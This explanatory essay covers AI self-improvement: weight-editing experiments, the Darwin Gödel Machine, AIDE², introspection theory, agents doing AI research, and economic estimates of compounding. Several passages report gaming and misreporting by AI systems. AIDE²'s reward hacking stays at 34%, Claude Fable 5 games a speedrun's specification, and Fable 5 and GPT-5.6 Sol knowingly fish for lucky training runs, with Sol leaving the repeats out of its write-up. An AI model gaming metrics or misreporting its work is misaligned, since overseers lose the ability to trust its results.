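The researchers damaged the copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers, spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's normal weights. Numbers spread 20 or 60 times as widely had done little harm in trials. The damaged copy solved none of 200 maths problems, while the original solved 58.5%. The model that did the repair ran on its own undamaged weights and was told only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

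The model first treated the earliest layers as the source of the damage, and its edits failed. It then found the damaged matrix by comparing the largest weights with typical ones. Capping the large weights there at five times the typical size made more answers run out of tokens, so the model dropped that edit and capped only weights more than 15 times the typical size. This didn't restore the original values, which the model never saw, but it made the random ones small enough to do little harm. The copy recovered to 33.0%. Its score on tasks with images also rose, from 7.3% to 70.2% across six benchmarks, against 84.3% for the original, although the model had used only written maths problems to make the repair.

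A more accurate diagnosis would have produced a better result. The model treated the damage as widespread and applied its rule to 19 healthy matrices as well as the damaged one. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy reached 55.0%, 22 points higher than with all the changes.

Smaller models missed the fault even when their code's output showed it. The 9B model's code printed the spread of every matrix of the same type as the damaged one. One spread was about eight times as large as any other, but the model did not report it.

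A repair like this can only restore ability the original already had. It could still be valuable to a system that edits itself, because some of those edits will do harm. But the repair needs a healthy copy to carry it out, and a developer who has one can simply use that copy instead.

### A small model in a continuous loop

Ling and colleagues let the edited model make the next edit, which Fan and colleagues had not done. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model whose loops Astra had reduced in the MIT experiments. The model chose from 318 matrices and lists of weights, and received statistics and up to 64 values for the ones it picked. It then proposed a simple operation on a block of weights, such as adding a number or setting the block to zero. A separate program tested the proposal on practice questions and kept it if the score rose enough.

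The best of many runs raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 11.8% to 62.2%. The best run on MATH-500 raised the score from 7.0% to 32.2%. Six runs that the researchers had picked in advance for each set of problems gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500, which is still a lot for a model this small.

The model had little understanding of its edits. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke a rule stated in the prompt. One of its best edits brought GSM8K accuracy to 61.0%. The model had read that the average of one list of weights was −1.979. It multiplied part of another list by that number and added the same number to the first list. Its explanation was that someone had mistakenly multiplied the weights by −1.9795 and that the edit removed this scaling. Removing it would have required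 division, so the edit applied the scaling instead. The full explanation for another accepted edit was "The cost of one chair is $11," which the model had copied from its answer to a practice question.

Explanations like these matter to anyone who hopes to supervise self-editing by reading a model's reasons. The tests could show that the edit worked, but a reader couldn't tell why from the explanation.

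### Random edits as a comparison

To test whether the good edits came from luck, Ling and colleagues built a program that picks edits at random and gave it the same number of attempts and the same rules for keeping an edit. On GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8%, against 31.9% for the best self-edited model in that comparison. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement, while self-editing reached 17.3%. With about 70% more attempts, random search reached 13.6%. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance on the harder problems and no better on the easier ones.

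The researchers applied 352 random edits one at a time. Most made no clear difference or harmed the model, but multiplying 4,096 weights by −2 in a single edit raised GSM8K accuracy to 22.3%.

Random search works here because the model had a crude fault. It failed to finish about 90% of the questions, and almost every answer that an edit corrected was one the original model had never finished. Across all the edited models, accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the share of unfinished answers rose. Anything that disturbed the repetition had a fair chance of helping. The 27B model's gains also came from finishing more answers.

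The comparison doesn't cover the largest gains. The researchers compared random search with a version of the experiment that listed the weights in random order, but the scores above 60% came from a version that listed them layer by layer. There, the model mostly edited the weights at the top of the list, which happened to include a set that controls how fast the first layer forgets. All 15 of the best models from the ordered version had changed this set, and none of the nine from the shuffled version had. The researchers had chosen the order, so they had unintentionally pointed the model towards a good place to edit. A random editor that also favoured the top of the list might have done just as well.

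### What would count as compounding

A model can raise its score several times by editing itself without getting better at editing, so a series of successful edits does not necessarily mean that its improvement is compounding. Experiments can test for compounding in two stages.

The first is to have the original model and the edited one each edit the same set of networks, with the same tools and number of attempts. If the edited model's changes help more on average, the recursive gain a is above zero. Neither editor should have worked on the networks before, or the edited model will look worse only because it has already used up the easy fixes in its own weights.

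The second stage is to run a chain of edits, because a better editor may still fall behind as the remaining problems get harder. For example, an editor frozen at its original weights might gain 4, 3 and 2 points in three successive rounds. If a model that edits itself gains 4, 3.5 and 3 points, its earlier edits are helping, but its gains are still shrinking and will taper off. If it gains 4, 4.5 and 5, its gains are growing, at least for a while. Because accuracy can't go above 100%, a measure such as the compute needed to solve a fixed set of problems would be better.

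| Study | Who makes the next change? | Did the changed model become a better improver? | What happened in later rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zweiger and colleagues | The model, after training in the outer loop | Yes, at writing training material | Diminishing returns after two rounds |
| Fan and colleagues | The original model, every time | Not tested | Every session started afresh |
| Ling and colleagues | The edited model | No clear sign of it | The best runs improved, typical ones stalled |

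In the study by Ling and colleagues, an editor frozen at its original weights did about as well on average as one that changed along with the problem-solver. This is the most direct evidence so far on recursion through weight editing, and it is negative, but the set-up made a positive result unlikely. The model solved problems with its written reasoning switched on and proposed edits with it switched off, in replies of at most 150 tokens. An edit that stops long reasoning from repeating itself can't do much for an editor that never reasons at length. The comparison also used the shuffled list, where most runs changed the model's ability only modestly.

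Gains did not compound in longer runs either. Ling and colleagues let some of the best models continue for eight more rounds. One rose from 28.7% to 62.2% on GSM8K, mostly because it found the edit to the first layer's forgetting rate soon after the switch to the ordered list. Runs chosen in advance did less well. The best of those on GSM8K scored 53.3% after four rounds and 51.6% after eight, and one on MATH-500 fell from 28.4% to 23.4%. On average, accepted edits across all twelve long runs on MATH problems did not change accuracy on separate questions.

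The 27B model would be a fairer test subject, because it reasons at length when it edits. An edit that helps it reach conclusions might also help it finish its analysis of its own weights. One next step that Fan and colleagues list is to have the edited model run the following session on itself.

Such a test would take a modest amount of compute. In the eight sessions, the gain averaged 1.4 points with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the edited model were 50% better at editing, its sessions would gain 2.1 points on average, a difference of 0.7. With 100 sessions for each editor, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.35 points, which is half the expected difference. The 200 sessions would take about 600 chip-hours, or one day on 25 chips, plus the time to evaluate the edits. Detecting a 10% improvement with the same reliability would take 25 times as many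 sessions.

### The introspection threshold

One explanation for these weak results is that the models' representations of themselves are too incomplete. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that sustained self-improvement requires a system to have a sufficiently complete model of itself. They adapt the idea from von Neumann's threshold of complexity, below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. In their version, a model must reach an "introspection threshold" before each round of self-improvement can bring real gains. Until then, improvement stalls or errors pile up.

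Their argument starts by asking how a program can contain a complete description of itself, when that description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. Programmers solved this long ago with quines, programs that print their own source code. A quine consists of a piece of text and instructions that use the text twice, once as a recipe for the program and once as data to copy into it. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton works the same way, both following and copying a blueprint.

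A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene generalises the trick. Take any computable procedure f that turns one program into another. The theorem says that some program e behaves exactly as the program f(e) does, as if e had access to its own source code. Zhang and colleagues choose an f with three steps:

1. Simulate a program for a limited number of steps.
2. Score how well it did.
3. Write a modified version.

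The theorem implies that some program does all this to itself. It outputs a new program, which can do the same.

Zhang and colleagues then prove that a program of this kind can reach any other program through a finite series of changes, including changes to the part that makes the changes. They also prove that a self-contained program able to direct its own modification this completely must hold a full description of itself and a means of running that description. These results don't guarantee that the new versions are better, and they also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. They describe the claim that the threshold governs real AI systems as a conjecture.

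Zhang and colleagues list four abilities that introspection would require in a language model: building a model of itself, using it to predict its own behaviour, noticing where the predictions fail, and changing itself accordingly. They find that current models have only fragments of each, which they call quasi-introspection. A model can often predict which questions it is likely to get wrong, but studies disagree about whether it has any information about itself that an outside observer couldn't get. A model also has far too many weights to fit in its context window, and Zhang and colleagues see no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights.

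The experiments with the 27B model weaken that last obstacle. The model could write code to search its 27 billion weights and return a summary, so it never had to process them all at once. It could also run an actual copy of itself, which predicts its behaviour better than any internal self-model could. Given the right permissions, then, tools can supply much of what the four abilities require. The model must still decide what to look for and what the results mean, which the smaller models failed to do.

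Random search poses a harder problem for the conjecture. It improved the 0.8B model without any self-model, because testing identified the edits that worked. Biological evolution has improved organisms in the same way for billions of years. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe how random mutations in the blueprint of a self-reproducing automaton could lead to more sophisticated ones. The automaton has to copy its blueprint but not understand it. Their proofs concern the ability to reach every possible program on purpose, and a system may improve for a long time without that ability.

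The stalled runs fit the conjecture, since a system below the threshold should level off. A simpler explanation fits them equally well, which is that the model had one large fault, a few edits mostly fixed it, and nothing else was as easy to fix.

Self-knowledge probably matters, but its effect may be gradual. The 27B model lost 22 points because it misjudged the damage as widespread, and random search needed many more attempts than self-editing to make any progress on MATH-500. With a more accurate self-model, a model would waste fewer attempts and make fewer harmful edits, which would raise both the recursive gain and the share of it that survives. That could push R above 1, though without a sudden change at any particular level of self-knowledge.

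Researchers could test whether there is a threshold or only a difference of degree by giving one capable model increasingly accurate information about its own internals. At each level of accuracy, they would measure how much the model's edits help and how well the gains last over many rounds. The durability of the gains would jump suddenly if there is a threshold and rise steadily if there isn't.

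## Improving without access to one's own weights

A model's weights are only part of what does AI research. Liu and colleagues describe an agent as a model and a scaffold working in an environment, and each of these can change while the others stay the same. A company can therefore keep a model away from its own weights and still have it improve its tools, its instructions, the data for the next training run or the next model. These routes differ in who makes the change and in whether the gain reaches the system that looks for the next improvement:

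| Route | What changes | Who applies the change | Does the gain reach the next improver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the scaffold | Code, tools and workflow around the model | The agent, or a program that supervises it | Yes, if the rewritten agent makes the next rewrite |
| Improving prompts and memory | Text that the model reads | The agent or its developers | Yes, if the next agent reads the text and it helps with research |
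| Producing training data | Examples for a later training run | A training program | After that run, if the examples teach research skills |
| Speeding up training code and chips | The cost and length of each run | Engineers or agents, and factories for new chips | Indirectly, through more experiments for the same money |
| Designing a successor | A separate model | The laboratory, with its agents | Yes, when the successor takes over the research |

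### Bounded and open-ended loops

Many systems that researchers call self-improving never improve the part that makes the improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, classifies this work by what the system improves and how much of the improvement loop runs without people. A system may improve its behaviour in use, its trained abilities, the evaluator that judges its work, or the research process.

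The survey also separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. In a bounded loop, a model might draft a report, criticise the draft and revise it until further revision barely improves it. Companies routinely use such loops and can check the results. An open-ended loop has no natural stopping point, but the survey finds that it still has limits on everything researchers have measured. It needs outside evidence that a change worked, it uses a lot of computation, and a model trained on its own output can become narrower and worse.

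How much a loop improves a system seems to depend on the quality of that evidence. The survey ranks the possible signals, with formal verifiers (such as a program that checks every step of a proof) at the top and a model's own opinion of its work at the bottom. Systems with signals near the top have improved more. This probably helps explain why so many of the experiments involve programming, where an agent can run tests to find out whether its code works.

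### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody could build a practical one because such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. For example, an extra testing tool might confuse a coding agent's model instead of helping it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment.

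Their first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with frozen weights, and a short Python program that gave it two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent could rewrite this program. Each of the 80 rounds had four steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent's logs from earlier coding tasks go to a model, which proposes one new feature.
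3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The search program tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, and agents with more working children are less likely to, but every agent in the archive has some chance. To save money, the researchers tested each new agent on ten tasks, then on 50 more if it passed. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, they tested an agent on another 140 tasks if it solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked in the top two.

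The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first one. It could view part of a file by line number and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent could only view or overwrite the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

The archive mattered because the best agent's ancestors at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only the current best would have dropped them. A version without an archive, which always built on the latest working agent, did worse because one bad change made all the later changes harder.

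In a more direct test of recursion, progress continued when the improved agents did the rewriting. When the first agent did all of it, early gains were similar but soon tapered off. This suggests that the recursive gain *a* was above zero, unlike in the weight-editing experiment by Ling and colleagues, where a frozen editor did about as well as one that changed. Coding agents have an advantage because rewriting a scaffold is itself a coding task. But each SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees, so repeating the comparison often enough to rule out luck would be expensive.

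The headline scores are probably a little high, because a search that picks the best of many noisy results favors those that were partly lucky. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose 24 points (from 14% to 38%) on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 16.5 points (from 14.2% to 30.7%) on the full benchmark.

Most of the improvement still seems to be real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although the search had never used those tasks. The new scaffold also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one, while OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23% to 33%. A laboratory that replaces its model can therefore keep much of the improvement made to the scaffold.

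The frozen weights limited how much the Darwin Gödel Machine could improve. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly perfect scores within two years, a much larger rise than the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved with one model.

The rules for choosing parents were fixed too, and later systems have loosened them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how all its descendants perform. This comes closer to selecting for the ability to improve. Hyperagents go further and make the procedure for modifying agents editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

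### AIDE²

Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, applied a similar idea to machine-learning research. Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes the company's agent, AIDE, as a tree search over programs. AIDE writes a program that trains a model, runs it and records the score. It then refines one of the promising programs, and each refinement adds a branch to the tree.

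AIDE² puts a second loop around the first. An outer agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the new version then works on research problems. The outer loop keeps a rewrite if the new version gets better results under fixed conditions.

| Loop | What it changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine: rewriting | The agent's Python code | The model's weights |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: search | Which agents are in the archive | The benchmark and the rules for choosing parents |
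| AIDE²: inner loop | Programs that solve a research problem | The research agent's code |
| AIDE²: outer loop | The research agent's code | The hidden metric and the conditions for selection |

Weco published its results on 14 July 2026. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco's system worked alone for eight days and produced a better scaffold than the one experts had tuned by hand for two years. That is about 90 times faster in calendar time, although the experts presumably had other work and began with weaker models.

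The outer loop scored each version on a metric that the research agent could not see, so a trick that raised only the visible score earned no reward. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking (raising a score without doing the task properly) fell from 63% to 34% over seven versions. The rate fell although nobody had told the agent to cheat less, but 34% is still high for a system that works unattended.

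Weco called this the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. It is good evidence that an agent can improve a research agent faster than people can, but the loop is recursive only if the improved agent does the next rewrite. If the same outer agent continues, it is no better at rewriting than before, and the gains should taper off as they did when the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent did all the rewriting.

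### Prompts, memory and training data

Changing what a model remembers can matter as much as rewriting its tools. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from ARC, a family of puzzle benchmarks. The official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually cut off its record of older moves. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the old material, without changing the weights, the model's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

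Models are getting better at using their own experience. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Playing doesn't change a model's weights, so the lessons must have reached later games as text. An agent that kept written notes on its failed experiments could share them with thousands of copies at once. But notes help only with what a model can put to use just by reading them, and each copy has to use computation to read them every time.

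Training data can put the same lessons into the weights. In STaR, a model writes out solutions to problems, a program discards those that don't lead to the right answer, and the model trains on the rest. R-Zero, another of the systems that Liu and colleagues describe, alternates between training a challenger that sets problems and training a solver that works on them. SEAL, described in the previous section, learned to write more useful training examples.

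When a model writes training examples for itself, it supplies only text, and a training program that someone else controls writes the new weights. The model therefore doesn't need permission to open the weights file. It can still have a large influence on the result, because the examples determine what the training program reinforces. Improvement takes longer this way than by editing a prompt, and examples about school maths won't necessarily make the model better at AI research.

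### Faster training code and faster chips

An agent can also reduce the compute that everyone's experiments need. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have already removed much of the inefficiency from the code that trains leading models.

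Similar tests had less dramatic results. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access compete to speed up training. It found that the models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No agent came up with a fundamentally new method. In another contest, models had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, ranks Claude Fable 5 first for speed, but also for satisfying the letter of the task while evading its purpose.

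Faster code gives the next improver shorter runs or more experiments. An agent can achieve this within hours by rewriting a kernel, a small program that does arithmetic on a chip. Designing a better chip helps only once a factory has made it, so the cycle delay is far longer. Neither kind of work requires access to any model's weights.

### Designing a successor

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The old model helps to write the training code, prepare the data and choose the experiments. A training run then produces the new model, and the old one stays unchanged. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement.

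Models already do some of the work of training other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a prompt that left many details open. Sol was not yet training its own successor, since Luna is the cheaper model and did not take over Sol's research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

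*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well agents choose training methods for another model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to reduce one fault, such as deception or flattery, without harming the target model's general ability. It searched the literature, proposed a method and data, trained the target for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the scores to plan its next attempt.

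The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the target. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve the results. The agents had the advantage of a clear score to aim for and could try again every half hour. But for faults that benchmarks measure well, they already chose better methods than the researchers did.

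A rule that protected only a model's own weights would allow all of this, because the agents used an ordinary training program to change a different model's weights. If that model later took over the research, the system doing the improving would itself be better, but only after a normal development round.

### Volume of code and progress in research

AI companies have published many figures on how much of this work their models do, and most measure activity. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower,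 and cites work by METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps.

Even an accurate figure for how much faster coding has become would overstate the speedup in research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a research project and becomes eight times as fast. The project then takes 60% + 5% = 65% of the original time, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still go only about 1.7 times as fast. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck.

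OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day on agents. Both figures measure inputs to research. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had more chips by then. OpenAI doesn't expect research progress to keep pace with these measures.

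The report is more informative about where people are still necessary. Someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some results from a second OpenAI report, published in November. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

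To measure judgement more directly, Anthropic staff found 129 moments in real research sessions just before a researcher went off in an unhelpful direction. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 others, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Such a model could be useful as a second opinion, but a laboratory that let it overrule good researchers would be worse off.

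Agents can do much better with a fixed goal. Anthropic gave a group of them the open safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

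### A test of inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a useful new method from scratch. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method published too recently for the models to have seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

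Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, comparing scores after similar amounts of time and excluding gains that broke the rules of the task. On a more generous reading it achieved 35%, but it also slowed training. The method seems to have been a copy of techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the luckiest scores, and their working notes show that they knew they were doing this. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. In a self-improving loop, this reduces the surviving share χ because people have to check every result before they can build on it. A laboratory that skipped the checks would adopt methods that do nothing.

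Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so part of the difficulty is implementing an idea rather than coming up with it.

The test sets a high bar because it compares the agents with a human success, while most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail too and go unpublished. The test also covers only one invention. Still, the result fits with those of CRUX, a Princeton project in which researchers graded agents' papers on their own research questions and, MINT Research reports, rejected them. Agents do best when someone has already decided what to measure, and that decision is a large part of the work in open-ended research.

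Anthropic replies that most progress doesn't depend on big ideas. Laboratories make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at that. If Anthropic is right, agents could raise the recursive gain by taking over this routine work while people supply the ideas, even if the agents never invent anything like SDPO.

### The laboratory as the system that improves

In the original argument, one program rewrites itself. In the routes described here, the thing that improves is more like a laboratory, including its staff, its models and their scaffolds, and its code and data. The laboratory can get better at making models even if each model's weights stay fixed after training. Engelbart's team also improved its own tools, but its designers stayed the same. An AI company can replace the designer with a newer model, at least for the part of the work that its models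 do.

Burtsev's equation for a small lead already describes a whole research operation, so it needs only a small change to cover two routes with different delays. Suppose that scaffold changes contribute R₁ to the reproduction number after a delay of τ₁, and successors contribute R₂ after τ₂. The growth rate λ then satisfies

λ + vσ = vσ[R₁·exp(−λτ₁) + R₂·exp(−λτ₂)]

By the same reasoning as before, a lead grows if R₁ + R₂ is above 1. The delays affect only how fast it grows.

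Suppose, as an invented example, that scaffolds contribute 0.3 after a week and successors 0.9 after six months, with vσ at 2 a year as in the slower case above. Neither route could sustain growth alone, but together they contribute 1.2. The growth rate is about 0.21 a year, so a lead doubles every 3.2 years. If the models could edit their own weights and return the whole 1.2 within a day, a lead would double every 1.7 years. Withholding that access would roughly halve the growth rate in this example, but the loop would continue. To stop it while scaffolds still contributed 0.3, the laboratory would have to bring the successors' contribution below 0.7, for instance by having its models do less of the work of designing successors.

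## Whether the gains compound today

The numbers in that last example are invented because no laboratory has published a measurement of its own reproduction number. Economists have tried to estimate which side of the threshold AI research is on from things outsiders can observe, such as staff numbers, chip prices and benchmark scores. Their answers depend mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how far better researchers can make up for a shortage of the computing power that experiments need.

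### Ideas get harder to find

A research field can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

Suppose 100 AI researchers, running on a fixed set of chips, take a year to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run 200 researchers. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes a year. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. If each needs one and a half times as much, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven.

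Economists measure this brake by the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, a return of 1 gives steady progress and a higher return gives acceleration. Eth and Davidson made an early attempt to estimate the return for AI in the 2025 Forethought analysis of a software intelligence explosion. They compared how fast efficiency had doubled in several areas of software with how fast research inputs had grown, and got a range of 1 to 4. Their analysis concerns what happens once AI does all of the research, so the estimate doesn't describe a laboratory that still depends on people.

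Tadepalli lists several other estimates: 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. The data are poor, and even small errors in them matter when a return is this close to the threshold.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

The second brake depends on how well human or AI research labour can substitute for the chips used in experiments. Researchers can save compute by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning more from small ones, but eventually they have to test an idea on a lot of chips.

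The elasticity of substitution measures how far this saving can go. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, it is the percentage by which a cost-cutting laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Suppose that labour and compute carry equal weight in research, and that AI gives a laboratory 100 times as much labour but no more chips. The standard formula then gives these results:

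| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort rises by a factor of | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely many brilliant researchers could at most double the laboratory's research effort. An intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

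One study tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, it compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of renting chips. The elasticity came out at 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

They then assumed that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, rather than on its raw compute, because useful experiments may have to get larger as leading models do. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

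The same history can suggest either that compute and researchers are substitutes or that they are complements. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. This strong response to the lower price suggests substitutes. But suppose a near-frontier experiment now also needs 100 times as much compute. Each experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and the company still runs the same number per researcher. It has accepted a large price rise instead of replacing experiments with people, which suggests complements.

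The data can't settle which description is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. On the other hand, if the first model were correct, allowing for the size of the training runs should not have changed its answer, but the answer changed completely.

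Compute may also limit the benefit of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that improvements in pre-training algorithms have produced gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case they describe, a better algorithm helps only if training compute also grows. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would then gain less from its discoveries than past progress suggests, however many researchers it had.

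### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough test of whether the loop sustains itself today. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and reasoned as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
2. Among past models, a 1% increase in training compute went with a rise of about 0.065 ECI points. If better algorithms work like extra compute, a 1% gain in efficiency is worth the same.
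3. To keep up the pace with no extra people or chips, that 1% gain in efficiency has to bring about 1% more research effort. If 0.065 points must bring 1%, a whole point must bring about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Under these assumptions, Anthropic's loop would be self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15% more productive.

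To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold gain from using Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4.

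The fourfold gain is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it to mean that AI helps as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, and argues that this is very unlikely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. A twofold gain over the 16 points would be only 4.4% per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort. If it counts for half, even a fourfold gain in labour doubles the effort, which again gives 4.4% per point.

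The loop could also be above the threshold because the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four would have added 19%.

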